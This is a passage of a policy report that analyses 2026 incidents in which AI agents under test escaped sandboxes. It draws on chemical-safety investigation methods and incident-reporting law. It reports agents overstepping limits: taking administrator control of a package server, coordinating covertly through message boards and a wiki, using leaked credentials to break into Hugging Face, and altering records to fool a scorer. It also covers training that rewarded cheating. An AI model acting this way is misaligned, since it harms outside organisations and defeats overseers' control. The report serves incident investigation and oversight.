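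Anthropic did something close to this when it trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible, and rewarded the model on them only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which its employees found more usable, and now thinks that leaving those tasks out was a mistake. Comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of those tasks, though, because the released version's training also penalised asking the user unnecessary questions.

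In a cleaner later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model saved midway through training and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. It then scored the model's biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was 5.2 for the saved copy, 2.8 after the extra training and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the tasks reduce biased reasoning, but weaker evidence that their absence caused the attack through PyPI, because the scores come from simulations and training results vary somewhat between runs.

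Anthropic also tested the suspected cause by training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, then putting it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarding cheating in training can lead to this kind of attack. But Anthropic was trying to produce a model that cheats, and OpenAI's training may have rewarded cheating much less.

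OpenAI could test its own explanation by returning to a copy of the research model saved before the suspect training. It would train one branch as before and another without the rewards for cheating, then give both the same impossible tasks and a message board. It would need to train each branch several times to rule out chance, which would be expensive for a large model.

### What a locked-away model prevents

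Investigators can't run any of these experiments on the research model while OpenAI keeps it locked away. They can still read what the agents wrote, but they can't remove the warning about scoring to see whether the attack disappears, or retrain the model from an earlier copy.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the best available substitute because it took part in the attack, but one model's behaviour can be a poor predictor of another's. Anthropic restarted nine models from the point where its research model had recognised a real company. The research model stopped within ten steps in 5.5% of reruns, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 14% and Mythos 5 in under 1%. The other six never stopped. Experiments on Sol could show that impossible tasks can lead an agent to attack, but not how much they contributed to the behaviour of the research model it is standing in for.

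Anthropic's incidents are easier to investigate because the company can still run the models. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, and AISI has said it intends to have METR review its own case. METR's access at Anthropic includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR could search them for runs in which the same models faced an impossible task and gave up, and then work out what was different.

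## What part did the organisation's decisions play?

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet and four days before they broke into Hugging Face. By then, agents had been misusing the company's package server for eleven weeks, and some staff had noticed. Investigators can rerun an agent to see what it tends to do, but to explain the restart they need to know who decided on it, what those people had been told and which rules they were following.

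### AcciMap: tracing causes up to government

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, developed AcciMap in the 1990s. The investigator divides a page into levels, usually six, with equipment at the bottom and government at the top. Each decision or condition goes at the level where somebody made or allowed it, and arrows connect it to what it affected. Rasmussen thought that people at every level adapt to pressures such as cost and workload, often without seeing that others are using up the same safety margin.

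Press reports can inform the upper levels of an AcciMap for the OpenAI case. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that no US law required the company to disclose such incidents, and that OpenAI said the industry had no standard for doing so. SiliconANGLE quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question".

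| Level | Decisions and conditions in the OpenAI case |
|---|---|
| Government | No US law required companies to disclose these incidents |
| Regulators and industry bodies | AI companies had no common standard for disclosure |
| Company management | OpenAI treated misalignment largely as a research question |
| Technical and operational management | On-call staff advised that a run could continue, and OpenAI later restarted its cyber tests |
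| Events and actions | Agents exchanged messages, took over the package server and reached the internet |
| Equipment | Many research jobs shared one package server and one login |

Every causal link needs evidence, and some of the possible links are weak. A disclosure law probably wouldn't have led on-call staff to stop a run in June. The link from company management is more plausible, because a team that sees agents' messages as a research finding has less reason to call security.

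### CAST: why a decision made sense at the time

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It treats safety as a matter of control. A plant operator, for example, has to keep the liquid in a tank below a certain level, and has a valve to close and a gauge that shows when to close it. Managers and regulators also have limits to enforce, ways of enforcing them and sources of information.

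The analysis has five parts. Investigators first gather the basic facts, including the hazard and the limits that should have contained it. They then draw the control structure, showing who was supposed to control what. Next they examine each party's responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed reasonable given what it knew. Fourth, they look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual change. Finally, they draw up a programme of improvements.

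In the clinic example, suppose the head of evaluations approved the sandbox because the contractor had signed a form saying the sandbox was offline. Recording that she "failed to check" would end the inquiry too soon. Under CAST, investigators would ask why she thought the form meant somebody had tested the connection, and why the form was her only source of information.

### What happens when researchers try several methods on one accident

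In 2008, six students and their teacher drowned when a river rose during a trip through the Mangatepopo gorge in New Zealand. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) analysed the accident with AcciMap, with STAMP (the theory of accidents behind CAST) and with HFACS, an aviation scheme that sorts causes into levels. The highest level in HFACS is the organisation, so it has no natural place for failures by government, but its fixed categories make it easier to compare many accidents.

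Underwood and Waterson (2014) compared AcciMap, STAMP and a method based on the Swiss cheese model by applying each to the fatal 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg, England. They found that all three could take account of the wider system. AcciMap and the Swiss cheese method gave more concise diagrams, while STAMP reflected systems theory more clearly. They concluded that the older Swiss cheese model was still workable.

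These studies are better evidence of what each method makes easy to see than of which method finds the true causes. The same researchers applied all the methods, so what they learned from one could influence how they applied the next. They also worked from completed inquiries, so none of the methods could draw on interviews that the original investigators never held.

The two methods suit different stages of an AI lab's investigation. An AcciMap fits on a page and can quickly show that an investigation has ignored management. CAST takes longer but is better suited to examining a particular decision, such as letting a run continue.

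### OpenAI's warnings, April to July

OpenAI's earliest known warning sign is from 20 April. It appears only in the table of events at the end of the company's technical report, and most accounts of the warnings begin in May.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who at OpenAI is known to have noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote an arbitrary file to the package server, the first known case | Not stated |
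| 8 May | An agent with an impossible training task tried to break into the server, failed, and left a file there by accident | Not stated |
| 12–13 May | An agent left a note asking for a missing file, other agents found such notes, and a message board developed | Not stated |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet by misusing the server | An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access at around this time |
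| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server | Not stated |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | On-call staff, who advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the server unavailable | Responders, who found that agents had gained administrator control |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed | The leaders of the response, who did not know about the message board or understand its significance |

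The first note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Agents could leave notes like this without bypassing any controls, so a security tool that detected only break-ins would probably have missed the start of the message board.

Some of the May activity looks similar to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which came more than six weeks later. On 13 May, an agent that needed the missing file searched Hugging Face and used a leaked user credential. On 26 May, agents with missing files found six more credentials and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity led to the break-in, and it came from a different kind of work.

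Agents were also using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. Nolan reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents over about two months. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of this, so it's unclear whether anyone could have connected the wiki with the package server before July.

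OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The table looks more alarming than the events did at the time, because OpenAI reconstructed much of it afterwards and nobody is known to have seen all the entries together before the attack. But staff knew about the late May observation and the 27 June alert while they still had time to act.

### The decision of 27 June

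In CAST terms, the on-call staff were responsible for keeping the agents' activity within the test, and they could recommend stopping it. They had good information, because they had found both the message board and the agents' route into the network.

OpenAI hasn't explained why they advised letting the run continue, but there are at least three plausible reasons. Scanning is normal in a hacking test, so they may have thought the agents were doing what the test required. They may have believed the agents were still cut off from the internet, not knowing what another team had seen a month earlier. Or they may have lacked a clear rule for stopping a test that other people needed.

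These explanations call for different corrective actions. If the staff misjudged the behaviour, they needed guidance on what is out of bounds in a cyber test. If they hadn't heard about the internet access in May, the fault was in how the research and security teams shared information. Better training would do little if they understood the danger but felt unable to interrupt the work.

Stopping the run would also have given responders more time to investigate. Agents had created two administrator accounts on the server the previous evening, but OpenAI describes finding unauthorised access of this kind only after the outage on 5 July. In the meantime, the agents kept control of the server for eight days.

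### The restart on 7 July

By 5 July, the responders knew that somebody or something had gained administrator control. If they saw the problem as a software flaw, it made sense to restart once they had fixed it.

The repair looks less adequate if the problem was a large group of agents that searched for weaknesses and told one another what they found, because such a group would probably try again. On-call staff identified the message board on 27 June, yet eight days later the leaders of the response did not know about it or understand what it meant. A CAST analysis would concentrate on how the response organisation failed to share that knowledge among its own people.

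The messages might have changed the leaders' minds. OpenAI's technical report states that responders preserved the old server's storage, but METR reported that the switch to a new server erased every message, and OpenAI's own summary describes the rebuild as clearing the board. Both accounts could be true if a preserved copy existed that METR never received. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the copy contained the messages or whether anybody read it before the restart.

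| Question for CAST | 27 June: the run continued | 7 July: tests resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | On-call staff gave the advice, but it is not stated who accepted it | Not stated |
| What did they know? | Agents were using the server to communicate and move through the network | Agents had gained administrator control, but the leaders did not grasp the role of the message board |
| What did they believe about the risk? | Not stated | Not stated |
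| Which rule or threshold applied? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Did anyone object? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What would have changed the decision? | Not stated | Not stated |

Outside investigators can't yet fill these gaps. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded earlier incidents and the company's handling of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that OpenAI's report leaves out employees' reasoning. CAST depends on that reasoning, so the omission is serious. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, and it plans new escalation rules. Without answers to these questions, it is hard to tell whether those rules would have changed either decision.

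### Near-miss reporting

The internal team's observation in May would have been more useful if there had been an established place to report it. After Texas City, the CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API) help develop a standard for measuring process safety. The result, API RP 754, sorts events into four tiers. Companies can report the first two publicly and use the others mainly to find problems at their own sites.

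The right-hand column below is one way to adapt the tiers to agent testing.

| Tier | In a refinery | In agent testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences, such as a death or major fire | An agent seriously harms people or systems outside the test |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | An agent gets out of its sandbox without causing serious harm |
| 3 | A challenge to a safety system, such as an emergency shutdown | An agent probes a barrier or finds an unapproved way to contact others |
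| 4 | Poor operating discipline, such as overdue inspections | Staff leave alerts unreviewed or skip a sandbox check |

The API standard counts a leak from a tank even if a surrounding wall catches the liquid. By analogy, the takeover of the package server on 26 June would be a Tier 2 event even though the agents were still inside OpenAI's network. The failed break-in on 8 May and the first note on 12 May would be Tier 3. A manager who saw two or three such reports about the same server might have been slower to let the run continue on 27 June.

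Counting events can mislead, as BP's injury rate did. A hundred harmless probes of one well-tested barrier may matter less than the first message between agents that are supposed to be isolated. Labs should therefore group reports by mechanism and investigate each new mechanism the first time it appears.

Labs will also need to protect reviewers from overload. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings about its training environments as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer. A lab could have a second person check a random sample of dismissed reports to estimate how many real problems it was missing.

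OpenAI began something similar to near-miss reporting in September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally. For a case like the one in May, the internal process matters more than the public reports, provided it reaches people who can stop a test.

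### Management of change

OSHA's process safety rule requires chemical companies to review changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures before making them, unless they are replacing something with an equivalent. The review must cover the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, any new procedures it requires, how long it will last and who has to authorise it.

The 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people, is the classic example of a change made without proper review. Staff had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that no suitably qualified engineer had designed. The pipe failed about two months later. The people who installed it had been trying to restore operations, much as OpenAI's responders were in July.

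OpenAI's rebuilt package server would have needed such a review. OSHA also requires a safety check before a company starts up a process it has significantly modified. OpenAI could have run a comparable check by letting the same models attack the new server on a closed network. Agents reached the internet within about a day of the restart, so even a short trial might have revealed the flaw. However, a trial with a few dozen agents could still have missed the flaw that tens of thousands found.

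AISI's admission that it was slow to reconsider open internet access is a less obvious case, because the risky setting had stayed the same while AISI changed the models. A more capable agent, like a more reactive chemical, is not an equivalent replacement, so the switch to Mythos 5 would have triggered a review under management of change.

In that review, the reviewer would have asked what Mythos 5 could do with open internet access that earlier models could not. AISI was also introducing a new cyber range in the same exercise, which would have been a second reason to ask. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the reviewer would have had a ready alternative to open access. An instruction not to contact real people would have been even easier to add.

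Evaluators can't fully assess a new model's abilities in advance, because they run these tests to find out what it can do. Chemical engineers have a similar problem with a new reaction, and usually try it at small scale before building a plant. AISI could likewise test each new model on a closed range first and open the internet connection only if the results justified it.

Models could also improve gradually without triggering a review, since each new version may look too similar to the last to need one. OSHA deals with slow change in plants by requiring companies to update their hazard analyses at least every five years. AI models change so quickly that labs would probably need to do this every few months. An approval that expires automatically would be simpler, because someone would have to renew it before the next test.

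AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests, changed how it makes risk decisions, and resumed most evaluation work by 1 October.

Anthropic had used strict change control earlier in the year. In April, it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month, after faults began to appear faster than staff could correct them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and required each repaired one to pass a new review before returning to use. But this work concerned training, and Anthropic later acknowledged that its wider safety effort that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all."

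### Between the lab and its contractor

Anthropic and Irregular each had part of the necessary knowledge. Anthropic knew the most about its models, while Irregular had built the environments the models would attack. Leveson warns that accidents are common where two parties' responsibilities meet or overlap, because each can assume the other has dealt with a hazard.

OSHA's rule requires a plant to tell contractors about known hazards, consider their safety records and periodically evaluate their work. Contractors must tell the plant about any special hazards their work creates. The rule applies to contractors who come to the plant, whereas Anthropic sent its models to work in Irregular's environments. A closer comparison is tolling, in which a chemical company sends its material to another firm for processing. The owner has to explain what the material can do, and the processor has to show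 that its equipment can contain it.

A similar exchange before the Anthropic tests might have exposed the misunderstanding over internet access. Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reported Irregular's view that models need internet access to fully test their cyber abilities. Anthropic had intended its agents to have none. If Irregular assumed the agents would have access and Anthropic assumed they would not, the companies could have read the same vague agreement differently. This is only a hypothesis, since neither company has published the agreement.

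"Human oversight" is also a poor place to end an investigation. An investigator using CAST would ask why one person's mistake was enough to connect a hacking test to the internet, and why nobody at either company was responsible for confirming that the test was offline. Irregular's managers could have required a check of every connection, and Anthropic's managers could have refused to send a model until they had seen the result.

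Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible, because problems can go unfixed when two companies each accept only half the responsibility. Its new rules for outside testers include a trial in which the model tries to escape under close supervision, but the testers run these trials themselves. Anthropic could strengthen the rules by withholding access to the model until one of its own staff has checked the results.

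Anthropic could not have known whether other labs' tests had the same fault. Only Irregular, which served several of those labs, could compare their set-ups. A contractor with many customers should therefore be required to warn all of them when it finds a fault in one customer's tests, and its confidentiality agreements should allow it to do so.

### If everyone contributed, is anyone responsible?

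An AcciMap can contain dozens of boxes, from a software flaw to an act of Congress. Critics object that this spreads blame so widely that nobody is held accountable. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a version of this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Executives in particular might welcome a report that attributes an accident to the system.

James Reason, whose Swiss cheese model encouraged investigators to look beyond the person who made the last mistake, later asked whether their search had become too broad. Distant causes such as commercial pressure exist in many organisations that never have an accident, and managers often can't change them. By that reasoning, competition between AI labs explains little about why one run continued on 27 June.

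The best reply is that tracing a cause and assigning responsibility are separate tasks, and that a good CAST analysis makes the second easier because it lists what each party was supposed to control and what power it had to do so. If the analysis found that no manager had set a threshold for stopping a cyber test, that finding would point to a particular manager's job, whereas "on-call staff made an error" points only to whoever was working that day. Explaining why a decision made sense to the person who made it does not excuse recklessness or prevent an employer or court from acting on it.

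This reply works only if the findings identify roles. OpenAI refers to "leaders responsible for incident detection and response" and to "process and operating practices", but does not say who could have stopped the run or who approved the restart. It could name the positions involved without naming the people. Someone would then be responsible for each finding, and whoever is responsible for the decision to restart would have to explain what conditions must be met before another restart.

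## Who should investigate, and what should be published?

METR was the only outside team to investigate on site, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the question of who approved the restart of the company's tests. A US chemical company has much less control over an inquiry into a fatal accident, because the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) can enter the site, choose its own questions and publish the answers even if the company objects.

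### What the CSB can do

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) through the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, after growing frustration that existing agencies were not investigating chemical disasters adequately. It modelled the agency on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane and train crashes, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*.

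Since March 2020, the CSB's accident reporting rule (40 CFR part 1604) has given a plant's owner or operator eight hours to report an accidental release that killed or seriously injured someone or did substantial property damage. The rule doesn't cover near misses, so the CSB may never hear about them, even though its mandate extends to some incidents that only had the potential for serious harm.

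Investigators can inspect "records, files, papers, processes, controls, and facilities" and take samples, according to the statute quoted in Lion's *Know Your Safety Agency*. They can also subpoena witnesses and documents. For an AI incident, comparable powers would cover transcripts, network logs, staff messages and the model itself.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) can't fine a company or order it to change anything. After an explosion killed two workers at a U.S. Steel plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, in August 2025, OSHA issued ten citations and fined the company $118,214. The CSB's final report recommended written procedures for flushing gas valves (Raby, 2026, *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2*). Separating investigation from punishment may make witnesses more candid, but they also know that OSHA may be investigating the same accident.

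Congress tried to reduce the legal risk of being candid in Chemical Safety Board investigations. According to the board's *Legislative Authority*, no part of its conclusions, findings or recommendations may serve as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the accident. Its staff also generally can't testify in such suits without its permission. Victims can still sue, but they need other evidence to prove their case.

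The Chemical Safety Board's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* explains that after the board makes a recommendation, its staff evaluate the recipient's response and its members vote on the recommendation's status. Neither companies nor federal regulators have to comply, but the EPA and OSHA must reply in writing within 180 days.

### The CSB's record

By its latest count, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had issued 1,061 recommendations and closed 932 of them, or 88%. The share that recipients carried out may be lower, because the CSB can also close a recommendation when the recipient's response was unacceptable or when events have made the recommendation irrelevant.

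The Chemical Safety Board's reports usually take more than a year. The four inquiries it finished in fiscal year 2025 took 365, 387, 419 and 465 days from first deployment to final report, according to its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). These figures leave out unfinished cases, such as an inquiry into explosions at a Dow plant in July 2023, which was still open when the fiscal year ended more than two years later.

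The CSB releases facts before its final report. In May 2026, a chemical tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and killed 11 people. Three months later, the CSB disclosed that a contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before the failure (Rush, 2026, *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure*). The CSB was still investigating why the tank had failed, but other plants could already check whether they had ignored similar warnings.

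Most accidents don't get a full inquiry. In fiscal 2025, companies reported 120 incidents to the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which sent investigators to six new ones. It has begun publishing short summaries of the others. According to Processing's *Chemical Safety Board releases Volume 4 of Incident Reports* (2026), these give a probable cause based on what the companies submitted. The summaries show which kinds of accident are common, but they are much weaker evidence of causes because nobody from the CSB has inspected the site.

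### Criticism of the CSB and the threat of closure

The White House wants to close the CSB, arguing that it duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, replied in Maui News that those agencies mainly look for violations of existing rules, while the CSB can examine causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue or a poor safety culture. The chemical industry's trade association has lobbied to keep the CSB, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. This is fairly good evidence that companies find the CSB's reports useful, since the reports also embarrass them.

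Critics of the CSB's management have had a stronger case. In *Whistleblower Reprisal and Management Failures at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board* (2014), House Oversight Committee staff accused the agency's leaders of retaliating against whistleblowers. By July 2022 the agency had 17 unfinished investigations, some dating back to 2016. It reported that it had cleared that backlog by December 2023 (Chemical Safety Board, 2023).

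Only two of the Chemical Safety Board's five seats are filled, and both members' terms expire in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness* (2026). AIHA (2026) reported that with one member left, the board could approve a budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation.

Congress gave the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) $14 million for fiscal 2026. The CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* shows that the president's budget proposes no funding for the agency in 2027, while a House bill would provide $8 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill only on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Congress has rejected every earlier attempt to close the agency, but an investigator that may lose its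 funding each year will struggle to keep experienced staff.

### The terms of METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The team consisted of two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days.

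The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models were involved
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed

OpenAI asked for the last question. METR could therefore consider whether ExploitGym, which outside researchers designed, helped cause the attack, but not whether OpenAI's training or management did. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended this imbalance, but it limited the causes METR could find.

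OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. That range excluded the earlier message boards and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

METR could describe the scope and terms of the agreement in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR stated at the top of its report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted it.

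METR took no payment, but it accepted the free computing credits it needed to analyse the transcripts. It also depended on OpenAI to raise its usage limits tenfold and to switch off the safety classifiers that initially interfered with the analysis.

METR knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledged that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive findings.

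| | CSB | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The CSB, within its statute | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions |
| How do investigators get evidence? | By legal right, including subpoenas | OpenAI chose what to provide, and METR could ask for more |
| Who decides what to publish? | The CSB, which must protect trade secrets | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
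| Who pays? | Congress | METR took no fee but used OpenAI's computing credits |
| How long does it take? | 365 to 465 days for the reports finished in fiscal 2025 | 28 days from agreement to publication |
| Does it recommend changes? | Yes, and it tracks the response | No, corrective action was out of scope |

### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics object that OpenAI got the credit for an independent investigation while controlling the questions, the evidence and the final text. If METR had refused the terms or written something OpenAI disliked, OpenAI could have turned to someone else next time. The risk of losing future work can influence even an honest investigator, who may repeatedly choose the milder of two accurate sentences.

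The published report suggests that METR kept a good deal of independence. It disputed OpenAI's account of why the agents broke in, and described the weaknesses of the evidence in enough detail for critics to use them. But readers can't see any sentences METR softened or questions it decided not to press.

The best argument for voluntary access is that the alternative in July was probably no outside inquiry. METR had no legal right to enter OpenAI, yet it published a detailed account six weeks after the attack ended. A typical CSB inquiry would barely have begun by then. OpenAI's researchers answered METR's questions during a busy period, and the company gave it over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR argues that a good experience on both sides makes the next company more likely to agree.

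Voluntary access is least reliable in the cases that most need investigation, because a company with more to hide has more reason to refuse. Google, for example, confirmed its agents' intrusions only after a newspaper asked. If companies choose when to invite investigators, the public record will mostly describe incidents at relatively cooperative companies.

A company could fix some of these problems without a new law by agreeing on terms with an investigator before an incident. A standing contract could let the investigator choose the dates and questions, give it the same access to logs as the company's own responders, and send disputes about redactions to a third party. In July, OpenAI kept METR from examining the restart decision by leaving that question off a list, which would have breached such a contract.

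### Legal privilege

A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to run its investigation through lawyers. US law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice, and many documents they prepare for litigation. It doesn't protect the underlying facts. A lab could keep a lawyer's memo about the decision of 27 June confidential, but a court could still make the on-call staff testify about what they knew.

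The protection is also unreliable for investigation reports. After a 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One had its lawyers hire a security firm to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Sharing a report widely can also weaken a claim to protection, so lawyers may advise a company to keep the report from the engineers who most need it.

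The CSB's statute deals with this problem better, because it allows publication and limits the use of the findings in court. METR's report has no comparable protection, so OpenAI's lawyers had to consider how every sentence might look in a lawsuit. That gave them a reason to ask for changes even where there was no trade secret to protect.

Extending the CSB's rule to AI would make it harder for some victims to prove what happened. If an agent deletes a small company's records, the company may lack the money and expertise to reconstruct the incident, and an independent report might be its best evidence. A law could keep the investigators' conclusions out of court but reduce the harm to victims by giving them access to the logs that concern them.

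### How to redact a report without hiding the lesson

OpenAI's redactions show how protecting trade secrets can limit what an investigation publishes. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let METR publish thirty. METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations. Readers lost little, because they mostly needed to know what an agent was considering, not its exact words.

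A more serious redaction removed some of the context about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. OpenAI believes the model's training contributed to the attack. To avoid the same mistake, other labs need to know roughly what the training rewarded, even if they don't need the method.

Investigators can judge each redaction by whether another lab could still use the report to check for the same fault. A lab could do so after reading "Agents reached the internet through a shared package server that the network controls did not cover", and that sentence wouldn't help an attacker. "Agents exploited a vulnerability in third-party software" is too vague because it doesn't tell the lab what to check.

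| Sensitive detail | What the report can say instead |
|---|---|
| The steps of an attack | Which control failed, what the agent reached and whether a fix is available |
| The name of a victim | What kind of organisation it was and what it lost |
| How the lab trained the model | Which behaviour the training rewarded, and roughly how often |
| An agent's exact words | A paraphrase, clearly marked |
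| A lawyer's advice | The facts, the causes and the corrective actions |

Some details are dangerous to publish only for a time. Software companies and security researchers often agree to withhold the details of a flaw until a fix is available, and a lab could do the same with the technical part of its report. It should give a date for publishing the withheld part, since a temporary redaction without a date can easily become permanent.

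An outsider who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions should also state whether the redactions affect the conclusions, as METR did. That statement is less convincing if the company can redact it, so the investigator should have final say over it.

### Does an incident inside a test count?

Companies will publish more if they have to report incidents to somebody. Current laws and bills mostly focus on catastrophes in deployed products, so they often don't cover test incidents.

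The European Commission published the final version of its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must submit an initial report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must also provide a root cause analysis. The code covers a model's whole lifecycle, so a test incident can count if the harm is serious. But the AI Act's duties concern models that companies place on the European market, so the code fits GPT-5.6 Sol better than OpenAI's research model, which was never meant for release.

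California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to warn an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger to life. Most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The category most relevant to testing covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it exempts deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

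The attack on Hugging Face could arguably fall into that category. ExploitGym was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply. But METR found that the agents that altered their records were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this didn't deceive the developer. Outsiders may never learn how companies interpret the clause, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The company has to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to analyse the causes.

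New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Amendments in 2026 brought its text close to California's, so it will probably treat test incidents much the same way.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is the clearest about tests but the least helpful, because it excludes them. It would require large AI companies to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

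The bill's sponsors unveiled it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged the attack, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The text is dated 13 July, so the drafters probably wrote the exemption before they could have known about the attack.

As introduced, the bill would probably exempt most of the incidents of 2026. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ends when an agent escapes, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and ExploitGym was clearly structured.

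Some exemption makes sense because labs provoke bad behaviour in tests to study it, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm regulators and might discourage testing. The bill could avoid this by exempting only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test. Labs would then have to report a model that breaks into a real company, but not one that tries to deceive a simulated manager.

Parts of the bill would help investigators. If the department orders a company to shut down a model after an incident, the company must preserve the model's weights and its activity data. The department could also subpoena documents and testimony. But it could impose fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order, so a company would be giving evidence to the agency that might punish it. The bill also exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information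 laws, and doesn't require the department to publish lessons from ordinary incident reports.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for first report | Does the company have to analyse causes? | Does an incident inside a test count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign | 2 to 15 days | Yes | Yes, if the harm is serious, but unclear for unreleased models |
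| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | No | Sometimes, with an exemption for tests designed to provoke deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No | Probably as in California |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 15 days | No | Mostly not |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting", would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal relied on annual updates to Congress instead of a standing system for reporting incidents, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Daniel Ho of Stanford urged lawmakers to add incident reporting because testing a model before release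 can't reveal everything that will go wrong afterwards. The incidents of 2026 showed that the testing itself can also go wrong, which is another reason to add incident reporting.

AISI published an account of its agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, although none of these laws would clearly have required a report. The agent caused no serious harm, and AISI is a government body rather than a developer.

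### Should there be a CSB for AI?

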